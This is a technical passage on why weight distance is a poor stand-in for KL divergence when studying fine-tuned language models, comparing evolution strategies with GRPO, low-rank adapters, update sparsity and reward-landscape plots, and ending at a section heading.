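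The KL of individual draws varies around this average, with a standard deviation of √(2 tr F²)/tr F as a fraction of the mean. This is 141% in the two-weight example, where one weight accounts for almost all of the KL. If 1,000 weights mattered equally, it would be 4.5%, and any two random perturbations of the same size, such as equal steps along the two random axes of a landscape plot, would cause nearly the same KL.

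A random step and a step of the same length in a direction taken from training can change behaviour by very different amounts. Suppose a model has a billion weights, of which 1,000 have an F of 100 and the rest have zero. A random step of length 0.1 spreads over all billion weights and produces a KL divergence of 0.0000005 nats on average. A step of the same length along one of the sensitive weights produces 0.5 nats, a million times as much.

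### The same policy at different weights

A model's weights can also change a great deal without changing its outputs. For example, a unit in a network might multiply its input by 2, set negative results to zero, and multiply by 3. Changing the two weights from 2 and 3 to 20 and 0.3 moves them a distance of 18.2, but the KL is zero because the product is still 6 and every output stays the same.

Language models contain many such pairs. In the common gated design, for example, multiplying a layer's "up" matrix by 10 and dividing its "down" matrix by 10 leaves the output unchanged. So does multiplying the scaling factors of a normalisation step by some number and dividing the matrix that follows by the same number.

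Adding noise with standard deviation s to both weights gives their product a variance of about s² × (2² + 3²) = 13s² in the original version and s² × (20² + 0.3²) = 400s² in the rescaled one. For small s, the KL is therefore about 31 times as large in the rescaled model. Its landscape would look between five and six times narrower, although both versions describe the same policy.

A common remedy is to scale the noise to the size of the weights in each tensor (a matrix or vector of weights stored as one block). If the noise is proportional to the weight it is added to, the variance of the product is 72s² in both versions, and the discrepancy disappears.

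The remedy works when the rescaling applies to whole tensors. Suppose instead that the layer has two of these units and only one is rescaled, giving incoming weights of 20 and 2 and outgoing weights of 0.3 and 3. The large weights dominate each tensor's norm, so the small ones receive far too much noise, and the KL is about 25 times as large as before. Scaling the noise separately for each unit would fix this case too. With either correction, though, noise in different tensors can still cause very different amounts of KL, because two matrices with the same norm can have very different effects on the output.

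Zhu and colleagues tested such changes in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They rotated some of the attention matrices in two layers and reordered the attention heads in one of those layers, without changing the model's function. A random rotation typically moves a matrix by about 1.4 times its norm, again at zero KL. They then trained the altered model by reinforcement learning and compared the weights that changed with those that changed when the unaltered model was trained. The overlap fell to chance level in the altered layers and stayed high elsewhere. So even the set of weights that training changes depends on how the model stores its function.

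### Evolution strategies and GRPO

Evolution strategies (ES) are training methods that work without gradients. They add random noise to the weights many times and move the weights towards the noise that scored well. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained the same model with ES and with GRPO, so their results allow an unusually clean comparison between weight distance and KL.

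The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 4.02 billion weights. The four tasks were Countdown (combine given numbers to reach a target), maths problems, multiple-choice chemistry, and BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. Each task had 200 training prompts. At every ES iteration, the researchers made 30 copies of the model and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.0015 to each weight. They scored each copy on the training prompts, standardised the 30 scores, and multiplied each copy's noise by its standardised score. They moved the weights by 0.00075 times the average of these products. GRPO used eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty, and both methods could change every weight.

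After training on Countdown, with 100 iterations of ES:

| | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single run (20.5% before training) | 75.1% | 74.5% |
| Accuracy, average of three runs | 74.5% | 69.2% |
| Weight distance from the original model | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| KL(trained \|\| original) on Countdown, average of three runs | 0.21 nats | 0.38 nats |

ES moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO but changed the outputs about half as much. Per unit of squared weight distance, GRPO's update caused roughly 14,000 times as much KL.

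The accuracies are similar but not exactly matched. The untrained model averaged 20.8% on Countdown in the ES experiments and 17.2% in the GRPO ones, so a few points of the difference may come from the evaluation. Only a much larger error would affect the comparison of weight distances.

In a smaller replication with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the results for ES and GRPO were even closer. ES reached 37.4% on Countdown with a KL divergence of 0.069 nats, and GRPO reached 37.8% with 0.072 nats. Hoy and colleagues tracked the weights of a Llama model during training and found that ES had moved them more than 50 times as far as GRPO had after the same number of steps.

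The researchers also moved the original Qwen model's weights along each method's update and measured accuracy at points along the way. Along GRPO's direction, accuracy rose within a very short distance and fell quickly beyond the trained model. Along the ES direction, it rose gradually over a much longer distance. They describe GRPO as following a narrow direction and ES as crossing a broad plateau. But when one direction produces 14,000 times as much KL per squared unit of distance as the other, its features should look about 120 times narrower when plotted against distance in weights, even if reward depends on KL in the same way along both.

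### Why ES travels so far

Most of the distance comes from noise. Imagine that reward did not depend on the weights at all. The 30 standardised scores would then be unrelated to the noise they multiply. Their squares always add up to 30, so each iteration would give every weight a random push with variance α²/N, where α is the step size (0.00075) and N is the number of copies (30). The pushes are independent, so their variances add up over T iterations. Summing over D weights gives

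expected squared distance = α² T D / N

For 100 iterations on the Qwen model, this comes to 7,542, or a distance of 86.8. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.28. They went on to train the same model on the other three tasks in turn, and the prediction continued to hold:

| After training on | ES, predicted | ES, measured | GRPO, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 86.8 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| Maths | 122.8 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
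| Chemistry | 150.4 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| BoolQ | 173.7 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

Nothing in the formula is fitted to the data. A run with random numbers in place of rewards would have moved the weights about as far, so the weight distance of an ES-trained model indicates almost nothing about what it has learned. In longer runs of 500 iterations, squared distance grew at a rate within 4% of the prediction for both Qwen and Llama. The exceptions were the small vectors of scaling factors in the normalisation layers. Many of these moved quickly and then stopped, which suggests that the reward constrained them.

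ES can learn despite this noise because useful pushes keep pointing the same way. A hundred equal pushes in one direction add up to 100 times the length of one, whereas a hundred in random directions add up to only about 10 times.

The updates from the two methods were almost perpendicular. After Countdown, the cosine of the angle between them was about 0.0001, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two random directions in a space this large would typically give 0.000016, so the updates overlapped, but only slightly. Hoy and colleagues suggest that both methods find a similar useful change, but that ES adds so much noise that the measured overlap is small.

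The numbers fit this explanation poorly. If ES had made GRPO's whole update and added unrelated noise, the cosine would be 1.00/87.28, or about 0.011, which is over 100 times the measured value. ES moved about 0.009 along GRPO's direction, less than 1% as far as GRPO did. Either most of GRPO's movement was also unnecessary, or the two methods raised accuracy through different changes. Accuracy did not drop along the straight line between the two trained models, but that is compatible with both possibilities.

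The noise formula gives a rough estimate of the noisy copies' KL from the model. Each copy's noise has a variance of 0.0015² per weight, about 1.2 times what the random walk builds up over 100 iterations. If the quadratic approximation holds, a copy's expected KL is therefore about 1.2 times the KL that the random walk causes. The trained model was 0.21 nats from the original on Countdown, and part of that must come from learning, so the copies were probably no more than about 0.25 nats away. Each copy was a distance of about 95 in weights from the model it came from, farther than the model moved during the whole Countdown run.

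### Movement on other tasks

A random walk affects every task, including those the model isn't training on. Hoy and colleagues measured KL(after || before) on all four tasks at each stage of the sequence. On maths prompts, the median KL under ES was 0.062 nats when training on Countdown, 0.041 when training on chemistry and 0.043 when training on BoolQ. These are similar, as one would expect from noise. The corresponding figures for GRPO were 0.050, 0.010 and 0.006.

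They summarised the pattern by dividing the average KL on the other three tasks by the KL on the task in training, after adding up each over the stages. The ratio was 0.53 for ES and 0.23 for GRPO, but its standard deviation over three runs was 0.41 for ES and 0.11 for GRPO. Some individual measurements varied far more:

| Trained on | Measured on | ES, median (range), nats | GRPO, median (range), nats |
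|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Countdown | 0.200 (0.187–0.232) | 0.381 (0.293–0.454) |
| Maths | Chemistry | 0.313 (0.272–1.276) | 0.010 (0.000–0.019) |
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 1.100 (0.106–3.062) | 0.117 (0.072–3.738) |
| Chemistry | BoolQ | 0.096 (0.086–0.127) | 0.038 (0.028–4.431) |

The averages can mislead here. When training and measuring are both on chemistry, the averages are 1.42 nats for ES and 1.31 for GRPO, but the medians differ by a factor of nine. One GRPO run trained on chemistry also moved 4.4 nats on BoolQ, more than 100 times the median. Each method has only three runs, so three more could easily change the chemistry results. The Countdown result is fairly secure because the ranges don't overlap.

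The wider drift of ES had mixed effects on general ability. By the end of the sequence, accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and risen to 78.3% with GRPO. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

### Which distance predicts forgetting

Forgetting offers another way to compare the measures, because a good measure of how far a model has moved should help to predict what it loses. Shenfeld and colleagues ran this comparison in their image-recognition experiment, where they could afford about 500 runs for each training method. A small network first learned to label both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. It then trained only on deciding whether a digit was even or odd, where any label with the right parity counted as correct. Forgetting was the loss of accuracy on clothing. For each measure, they fitted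 a quadratic curve and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(original \|\| trained) | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL, KL(trained \|\| original) | 0.93 |
| Total variation between the outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| L2 distance between the outputs | 0.56 |
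| Change in internal activations, L2 | 0.55 |
| Weight change, L1 (sum of absolute changes) | 0.34 |

The Fisher-weighted result doesn't contradict the formula that uses F to turn a small weight change into a KL. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix on inputs from the old task and the KL on inputs from the new one, so the two rows estimate different quantities. Many of the trained networks had probably also moved too far for a quadratic approximation to hold. The result is a reason to be careful when applying the formula to finished training runs.

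In the same small network, the experimenters worked out which set of correct labels was closest in KL to the original outputs and trained on it with ordinary supervised learning. The network then forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they deliberately changed the KL of the target and forgetting changed with it.

The relation is weaker in two later studies of language models. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on three tasks with GRPO and two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one using a larger model's answers and the other using the starting model's own correct answers. Across the 18 combinations, the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was 0.52. A straight line would account for 27% of the variation, but this isn't directly comparable with the 71% that Shenfeld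 and colleagues found in language models, because they fitted a curve.

Much of the weakness seems to come from pooling the tasks. KL ranged from 35 to 1,255 on Countdown and from 0.4 to 48 on MMLU. One model had a KL of 71 on Countdown and forgot nothing, while another had a KL of 3 on MMLU and lost 14 points. The correlations for the separate tasks, calculated from the published figures, are 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. Each correlation rests on only six models and depends heavily on GRPO, which always had low KL and little forgetting. Chen and colleagues point out that, of the two kinds of fine-tuning, the one with the higher KL sometimes caused less forgetting. They also estimated each KL from only 100 examples.

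In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown with both ES and GRPO and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. With ES, HellaSwag accuracy fell by about 10% in total and kept falling long after the Countdown score had levelled off. KL from the original model rose as accuracy fell, whereas with GRPO accuracy held steady over an even wider range of KL. Abdi and colleagues conclude that KL is a less reliable indicator of forgetting across the two methods. They attribute the forgetting to the size and density of the ES updates, which were about 1,000 times as large as GRPO's.

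Their GRPO runs included a small KL penalty and produced hardly any forgetting for KL to predict. Even so, it is a problem for a single curve of forgetting against KL if two models at the same KL forget different amounts. The drift that Hoy and colleagues measured suggests that this could happen because ES spreads more of its change onto other tasks, so the KL on Countdown prompts may understate how far the model has moved on HellaSwag. This is another reason to measure a landscape's KL and rewards on the same prompts.

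### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts which weight changes are possible during training. It freezes each weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. B has r columns, where r is the rank, often between 4 and 128, while the full matrix has thousands. *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this restriction limits KL.

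They derived a bound for a model with a single layer and yes-or-no outputs:

KL(trained || original) ≤ μ e^μ, where μ = √(rk) × ( ‖B₀‖ ‖ΔA‖ + ‖A₀‖ ‖ΔB‖ )

This μ is unrelated to the constant in Zhu and colleagues' bound. Here k is the number of inputs to the layer, B₀ and A₀ are the adapter's starting matrices, ΔB and ΔA are their changes during training, and ‖·‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The changes to A and B limit the change in the layer's output, which limits the change in log-probability, which limits the KL. The factor √r appears because a matrix of rank r has a Euclidean norm of at most √r times its spectral norm.

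The bound is far too loose to give a useful numerical limit. Rottman and colleagues also give a version that depends only on training settings. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and outputs, their learning rate of 0.000005, 300 steps and gradients of at most 1, μ is about 650 at rank 4, so the KL limit is over e^650 nats. Raising the rank from 4 to 128 increases μ by only about 43%, because μ depends much more on layer size than on rank. The derivation also assumes that both adapter matrices start at random values, whereas in practice B usually starts at zero. Rottman and colleagues present the result as qualitative intuition.

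Their experiments do show KL rising with rank. They trained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on school maths problems, and ranks of 64 and above gave about ten times the KL of ranks up to 16. With the Gemma model, training a rank-16 adapter gave at least ten times less KL than training all the weights. When they removed the KL penalty, the reward from full training fell to zero, while the adapter's reward barely changed.

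But every run used the same learning rate, and a higher-rank adapter has more weights to move at each step, so the higher ranks may simply have trained faster. Each setting also had only one run of 300 steps. Tuning the learning rate for each rank and comparing the runs at equal reward would distinguish between the two explanations.

Rank limits the directions available to an update but not its length, so a rank-one change can cause any amount of KL if it is long enough or points in a sensitive direction.

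### Sparse updates and rounding

Researchers have also measured updates by counting how many weights changed. Reinforcement learning seems to change surprisingly few. In the released models that Zhu and colleagues examined, 36% to 92% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning. A natural interpretation is that reinforcement learning edits a small, specialised part of the network.

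Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the sparsity to rounding. Models commonly store weights in BF16 (bfloat16). Near 0.02, neighbouring numbers in this format are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding erases a change of less than 0.00006. Spread evenly over 4 billion weights, GRPO's distance of 1.00 in the Hoy experiment is a change of only 0.000016 per weight. The ES distance is about 0.0014 per weight, easily large enough to survive rounding. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained in 32-bit precision instead, performance was the same and the sparsity disappeared.

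Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding makes the sparsity visible. They found that most of the sparsity disappeared at a higher learning rate, which makes the changes larger. But they argue that rounding cannot explain which weights change. They compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. Of the weights that changed in at least one of a given pair of runs, 55% to 60% changed in both, depending on the type of matrix. Independent changes at random positions would give 37% to 47%.

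Rounding could also produce some of this overlap. Storable values are closer together for smaller weights, so in every run the same small change can register in a small weight but be rounded away in a large one. Zhu and colleagues found that the changed weights were disproportionately small. The rotation experiment doesn't settle whether rounding contributes, because rotating a matrix also moves its small weights.

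A further experiment gives better evidence that training favours some weights over others. It allowed training to change only some of the weights and used forward KL from the original model to measure how closely each run followed ordinary training. Freezing weights that were both large and "principal" (large in a low-rank approximation of their matrix) left about 70% of the weights free, and the run closely followed the ordinary one in KL and final accuracy. Training only the principal weights, half of the total, progressed much more slowly. Which weights are free to change does seem to matter, but the number of unchanged weights in a bfloat16 file is poor evidence of this.

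The number of weights that moved is an even worse guide to KL. In the Hoy experiment, 88% of the weights moved by less than 0.00001 under GRPO, compared with 4% under ES, yet GRPO had the higher KL on Countdown.

### Where weight distance is good enough

Weight distance can stand in for KL along one direction from one checkpoint if the steps are small, because KL then grows with the square of the distance. If the KL is 0.02 nats at distance 1, it should be about 0.08 nats at distance 2 and 0.5 at distance 5. Measuring the KL at a few points, including the farthest, shows where this rule stops working. The same applies to random noise of different sizes around one checkpoint, if the researcher averages the KL over enough draws.

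The conversion rate from weight distance to KL divergence depends on the direction, so a landscape with two axes needs at least one measurement for each. Those measurements don't determine the divergence at points between the axes, because the quadratic formula for a combined step d₁ + d₂ contains a cross term, d₁′Fd₂. This term can be nonzero even when the two directions are at right angles in weights, since their effects on the outputs can overlap. If each step alone produces a divergence of 0.1 nats, the combined step can produce anything from 0 to 0.4 nats.

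The rate also changes from one checkpoint to the next. In the one-weight model, F is 0.25 when the model is right half the time and 0.0099 when it is right 99% of the time, so the same small step produces about 1/25 as much KL at the more confident checkpoint. In a real network, training may also make the outputs more or less sensitive to each weight, so the rate could rise or fall. Landscapes from early and late in training may therefore cover quite different ranges of KL, even when drawn on identical weight axes.

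## Reward landscapes and the claim that training turns local

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports that models trained with RLVR do better on a single attempt, but that the models they started from often do better over many attempts. This suggests that training may only make solutions the starting model could already produce more frequent. Such comparisons are based on the policies' outputs. In the draft study *RLVR Reward Landscape*, Israel Adewuyi (2026) instead examined the policies surrounding each checkpoint of a GRPO run, and inferred that training soon behaves more like exploitation close to the current policy than like broad exploration.

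### How to draw a landscape

A model with half a billion weights can move in half a billion independent directions, but a flat plot has room for two. The usual procedure is:

1. Freeze a checkpoint with weights θ.
2. Draw two random directions, δ and η, each with one Gaussian random number per weight.
3. Scale both directions to the size of the checkpoint's weights.
4. For each pair of coefficients (α, β) on a grid, build a model with weights θ + αδ + βη.
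5. Measure every model and colour the grid by the result.

Adewuyi scales each tensor of a direction to the norm of the matching tensor in the checkpoint, so a coefficient of 0.05 moves every tensor by 5% of its norm. With both coefficients at 0.05, the total distance is about 7.1% of the checkpoint's norm, because two random directions in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular.

The method comes from plots of training loss. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) showed why the scaling matters. They trained an image classifier with small and large batches of data, and the small-batch solution appeared to sit in a wider valley. With weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, the large-batch solution looked wider instead, although the small-batch one still made fewer errors on new images. They fixed this by scaling the noise separately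 for the weights feeding each unit. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) plotted reward instead of loss for simulated robots. *Cliff Diving* (Sullivan, Terry and colleagues, 2022) did the same for 27 common reinforcement-learning tasks. Easy tasks tended to have broad peaks, while games with rare rewards had surfaces that were mostly flat or very noisy.

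The directions can also come from training, as in *Magistral*, which used the two directions along which the saved checkpoints varied most. Along one of them, reward rose with answer length until the answers ran into the length limit.

### Three surfaces over the same grid

Adewuyi measured three things at every grid point: the training surrogate, the rollout reward and the KL divergence from the checkpoint.

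The surrogate is the quantity that GRPO maximises in place of the reward. It uses completions that the checkpoint has already generated, whose rewards GRPO has converted into values such as 1, −1, 1, −1. To score a perturbed model, one divides each token's probability under that model by its probability under the checkpoint, multiplies this ratio by the completion's value, and averages the results. At the checkpoint every ratio is 1 and the average is zero. A model with ratios of 1.1 on the good completions and 0.9 on the bad ones would score 0.1. This surface takes little compute because the perturbed model doesn't have to generate any completions.

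Near the checkpoint, the surrogate approximates the true change in reward well. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Estimated Uncertainty and Conservative Policy Optimization* (2019) states the standard theorem that the two have the same value and slope at the checkpoint itself. (For GRPO the match is looser, because dividing by each group's standard deviation gives some prompts more weight than others.) Farther away, the two can differ. Ilyas and colleagues found that they roughly agreed early in training, but that later, directions that raised the surrogate often lowered the reward.

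GRPO also clips the ratios, which lowers the surrogate away from the centre even when a perturbation is unrelated to quality. Suppose noise multiplies each token's probability by 1.5 or 0.5, equally often in good and bad completions. Without clipping, the average is zero. With Adewuyi's clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, tokens in good completions contribute 1.2 and 0.5, while those in bad completions contribute −1.5 and −0.8, because clipping limits how much an improvement can raise the surrogate but not how much a deterioration can lower it. The average is then −0.15. A peak in the surrogate at the checkpoint is therefore weak evidence about where good policies are.

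Rollout reward is the average score of completions that the perturbed model itself generates, so every grid point needs a new set. This is the surface relevant to exploration, but it takes the most compute to measure and can mislead when there are too few samples. Ilyas and colleagues found that a reward surface looked fairly smooth with many samples but jagged with the number that training algorithms typically use.

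The KL surface in Adewuyi's study shows forward KL from the checkpoint, so it can use the same completions as the surrogate. Its lowest possible value, zero, is always at the centre.

### Landscapes of a model learning to sort names

The task in Adewuyi's study is called alphabet-sort. In *RL Learning with LoRA*, kalomaze explains that the model receives names such as DenizCakir and must sort them by first or last name. In later turns it receives more names and must return the whole updated list, marking the new ones. According to *Exploring Environments Hub* (2025), a tutorial that uses the same task, a program calculates the reward by measuring the similarity between the model's list and the correct one and, by default, raising it to the fourth power. A similarity of 0.9 earns 0.66, and a similarity of 0.5 earns 0.06. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights averaged 0.40 over 15 attempts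 before any training.

Adewuyi trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on two-turn conversations for 150 steps of GRPO, with no KL penalty. The landscapes cover checkpoints saved every 10 steps and more closely spaced checkpoints from the first 10 steps. Each landscape has its own pair of random directions and a 21-by-21 grid of models, with coefficients from −0.05 to 0.05. All the landscapes use the same prompts, so differences between them do not come from easier or harder questions.

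Adewuyi reports 1,024 prompts, but there may have been fewer. The configuration lists a batch size of 1,024 with 16 rollouts per example. The training library came from Prime Intellect, and batch size in that company's prime-rl is the number of completions, not prompts. In kalomaze's experiments, for example, a batch size of 4,096 with 8 rollouts per prompt meant 512 prompts. If the landscape code counts the same way, it used 64 prompts, and each landscape needed about 450,000 rollouts instead of 7.2 million. Sampling noise would still be modest, since 1,024 rollouts give a standard error of about 0.01 if rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3.

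The main finding is that models with high reward tended to be those whose outputs had moved least from the checkpoint, as measured by KL. Adewuyi summarised each grid by the Pearson correlation between KL and reward, which runs from −1 to 1 and is negative when reward tends to fall as KL rises. The correlation was negative by step 10, and in the closer series it became strongly negative almost immediately. This early timing counts against the idea that the pattern is only a sign that a run has finished improving.

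Adewuyi calls it a relatively trivial baseline that low-KL policies lie close to the checkpoint, since KL is measured from there, but considers it nontrivial that reward is also concentrated there, when it could have peaked elsewhere in the slice. Adewuyi treats which nearby policy the optimiser selects as a separate question, and presents the study as a way to generate hypotheses to test on other models, tasks, noise scales and random seeds. As of December 2026, the paper was still marked as a draft and a work in progress.

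Adewuyi reports a limitation from early experiments with a Qwen2.5 model of the same size on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards. Most of the perturbed models scored zero over the same range of coefficients. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that, along random directions, a model's abilities stay almost constant within a certain distance and collapse quickly beyond it, mainly on tests that require the model to generate text. A grid can therefore show a plateau, a peak or a nearly empty map, depending on how its width compares with that distance. Sullivan and colleagues make the same point about plots along the gradient, where the choice of scale can make any peak look like a cliff or a plateau.

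### From the map to the conclusion

The argument for local exploitation can be set out as five premises:

1. Within each slice, reward tends to fall as KL from the checkpoint rises.
2. This pattern shows where good policies are, and is more than a by-product of damaging a working model with noise.
3. The slice is a fair sample of the policies that training could reach from the checkpoint.
4. The pattern appears by step 10 because training has changed the checkpoint's surroundings.
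5. If the good policies within reach are all at low KL from the current policy, training is exploiting what the model already does.

Together, the two premises would support the conclusion that RLVR turns local after a few steps. Adewuyi's measurements establish the first for one model on one task. The second is doubtful, because a policy at very low KL from the checkpoint produces nearly the same completions and so gets nearly the same reward, while large random changes mostly lower it.

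The fifth premise has a gap because the reference policy moves. Adewuyi measures KL from the checkpoint under study, and each checkpoint is the starting point for the next, so training that is local at every step can still end far from the original model. Suppose each of 150 steps moved the policy by 0.001 nats. If all the steps pointed the same way and the quadratic approximation held, the total would be 150² × 0.001, or 22.5 nats, because KL grows with the square of distance. If they pointed in unrelated directions, it would be about 0.15 nats.

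The timing is hard to interpret too. A checkpoint that scores poorly has little reward to lose, so at step 0 the reward may have varied too little for a strong correlation to show. Each colour map also has its own scale, so a drop from 0.9 to 0.1 and a drop from 0.21 to 0.19 can look the same. And since new random directions are drawn for each checkpoint, some of the change between landscapes could come from the choice of directions.

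### Whether training could reach the models on the grid

Training moves the weights much less than Adewuyi's grid does, although Adewuyi describes the grid as the locally reachable neighbourhood of the current policy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model changed its attention and feed-forward tensors by about 0.11% of their size. The models on Adewuyi's grid are 0.5% from the centre at the closest and 5% at the middle of each edge, so a training run like that one would end well inside the first grid square.

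Adewuyi's model was much smaller and may have moved farther. The optimiser, AdamW, changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. With a learning rate of 0.000006, ten steps could move a weight by about 0.00006, which is 0.3% of a typical weight of 0.02. So by the time the correlation had turned negative, the checkpoint had probably moved less than one grid square from its start. Over all 150 steps, the limit is about 4.5%, but a run would approach it only if each weight kept moving in the same direction at nearly every step.

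A short step in a direction chosen by training can change the outputs as much as a long random one, so a larger weight distance doesn't prove that the grid models are out of reach. Direction is the bigger problem. In the experiments of Hoy and colleagues, GRPO made its whole gain on Countdown by moving the weights a distance of only 1.00. Random directions barely overlap with that update, so a random step would typically need a length of about 60,000 to move as far along it. The whole model's norm is only about 1,300 if a typical weight is 0.02. A random slice through the original model would therefore almost certainly miss the improvement. If reward fell in every direction on the slice, the map would make it look as if the model had no better neighbours, even though GRPO went on to find one.

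Hoy and colleagues also used random directions as a control. General abilities declined along these directions much as they did along the ES update, but they declined faster along the GRPO update. Sullivan and colleagues saw a similar contrast in games and simulated robots, where reward often changed much faster along the gradient than along a random direction.

Random slices tend to look alike because the curvature along a random direction is close to the average curvature over all directions. For example, reward at a checkpoint might curve downwards with curvature −1 along 900 of 1,000 directions and upwards with curvature +1 along the other 100. Almost every random slice would then show a curvature of −0.8, give or take 0.03, and the checkpoint would look like the top of a hill. *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that random slices often misrepresent points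 with mixed curvature, called saddle points, in this way. *Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2019) similarly finds that, for loss, a good solution looks like the bottom of a round well in random directions, even if the region of good solutions extends a long way in a few directions.

Random perturbations have been more informative in small models. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, studied an agent in a 5-by-5 grid world with a good reward in one corner and a lesser one in another. About a quarter of the training runs settled on the lesser reward. Around such a policy, none of the random directions they sampled improved the reward, which fits a local optimum. When they added a bonus for varied behaviour to the objective, many directions improved this new objective. The study is a good precedent for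 using local geometry to understand exploration, but the researchers warn that in larger models the method is likely to miss some directions, possibly including those an optimiser would follow.

### What 441 grid points can establish

The 441 grid points are not independent observations, so the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.5, about −0.57 to −0.43 for a sample of that size, doesn't apply. For small steps, the KL over the whole slice is approximately aα² + bβ² + cαβ, so three numbers determine all 441 values. A similar approximation for reward needs six numbers: the reward at the centre, two slopes and three curvatures. A finer grid would give a smoother picture of the same slice but no information about other directions.

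A negative correlation can also coexist with better policies away from the checkpoint. Models on opposite sides of the centre have nearly equal KL when the steps are small. If reward rises towards one edge and falls by the same amount towards the other, the two effects cancel when one compares reward with KL. Suppose that

reward = 0.60 + 2α − 20(α² + β²)

KL = 200(α² + β²)

The best model is then at the edge of the grid, at α = 0.05 and β = 0. It scores 0.65 against the checkpoint's 0.60 and is 0.5 nats from it, yet the correlation over the grid is −0.36. With a slope a quarter as steep, the correlation is −0.84 and the best model scores only 0.603. So a strongly negative correlation, such as Adewuyi reports, means there is little improvement to be found along the two directions sampled, but it doesn't rule out improvement along others.

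Only 13 of the 441 models in the grid are within 1% of the checkpoint's weights, and 360 are more than 2.5% away. The correlation therefore depends mainly on heavily perturbed models, and hardly at all on the small changes that a few training steps might make.

More slices would help, but perhaps less than expected. *Roughness Index for Loss Landscapes of Neural Network Models* (2021) calls it a significant limitation that such plots depend on randomly chosen directions. The choice may matter less in language models, since statistical tests in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* supported the view that the basin shape is common across random directions. If so, further random slices would mostly repeat the first and still miss the rare directions that training follows.

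Another kind of check is to train the model again. Sullivan and colleagues trained 18 agents on each of four tasks and found that the surfaces for each task looked very similar. Adewuyi's checkpoints all come from one run of one small model on one task. A few more runs with new seeds would show how much the correlation and the step at which it turns negative vary between runs.

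## Why reward follows KL near a good checkpoint

Adewuyi's main result was that the best-scoring models lay close to the checkpoint in KL and that reward fell at higher KL. The first part was guaranteed. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, any policy at low enough KL from a high-scoring checkpoint must also score high, whatever the task and whatever training produced the checkpoint. The fall in reward at higher KL isn't guaranteed in this way, but adding random noise to a working model will usually cause it.

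### How far reward can move at a given KL

Take one prompt, and let p be the checkpoint's policy, q a perturbed model's policy, and r(y) the reward for completion y, between 0 and 1. The change in mean reward is

Σ r(y) ( q(y) − p(y) )

This sum is largest when r is 1 for every completion that q makes more likely and 0 for all others. It then equals the total probability that q adds to the completions it makes more likely, which is called the total variation distance (TV). Mean reward can therefore rise by at most TV and, by the same argument, fall by at most TV. For rewards between 0 and B, the limit is B × TV, as *Gaussian Imagination in Bandit Learning* (2022) proves.

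Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits TV in terms of KL, which gives

|change in mean reward| ≤ TV ≤ √(KL/2)

A KL of 0.02 nats allows mean reward to change by at most 0.1, so every policy within 0.02 nats of a checkpoint that scores 0.9 must score at least 0.8. At 0.5 nats, mean reward can change by at most 0.5. From 2 nats upwards the limit is 1 or more, so it no longer restricts the change. These limits hold for both forward and reverse KL, because total variation (TV) is the same in both directions.

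The limit can be almost exact. In the earlier example, where a model's accuracy goes from 50% to 60%, the KL is 0.0204 nats, which gives a limit of 0.101 for an actual change of 0.10. Because the limit depends on the square root of the KL, it shrinks more slowly than the KL does. To guarantee a change of no more than 0.01, the KL can be at most 0.0002 nats.

A landscape plots an average over many prompts, and each prompt has its own KL. Averaging the limits gives

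|change in average reward| ≤ average of √(KL/2) ≤ √(average KL/2)

The last step holds because an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) used this inequality to extend such a limit from single situations to an average over all the situations a simulated robot meets. *TMS* (2026) derives the language-model version for a set of evaluation prompts, with a constant twice as large, which would suit scores from −1 to 1.

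The middle expression is more informative when a model has moved unevenly. In the earlier example, the model lies 0.01 nats from the checkpoint on 500 prompts and 5 nats away on 12. Its average KL of 0.127 nats allows reward to change by up to 0.25. Computing the limit for each prompt, capping it at 1, and then averaging reduces this to 0.09.

These limits apply to the KL per completion. At 0.002 nats per token, a 500-token completion has a KL of 1 nat, which allows reward to change by up to 0.71.

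### Checkpoints that score very high or very low

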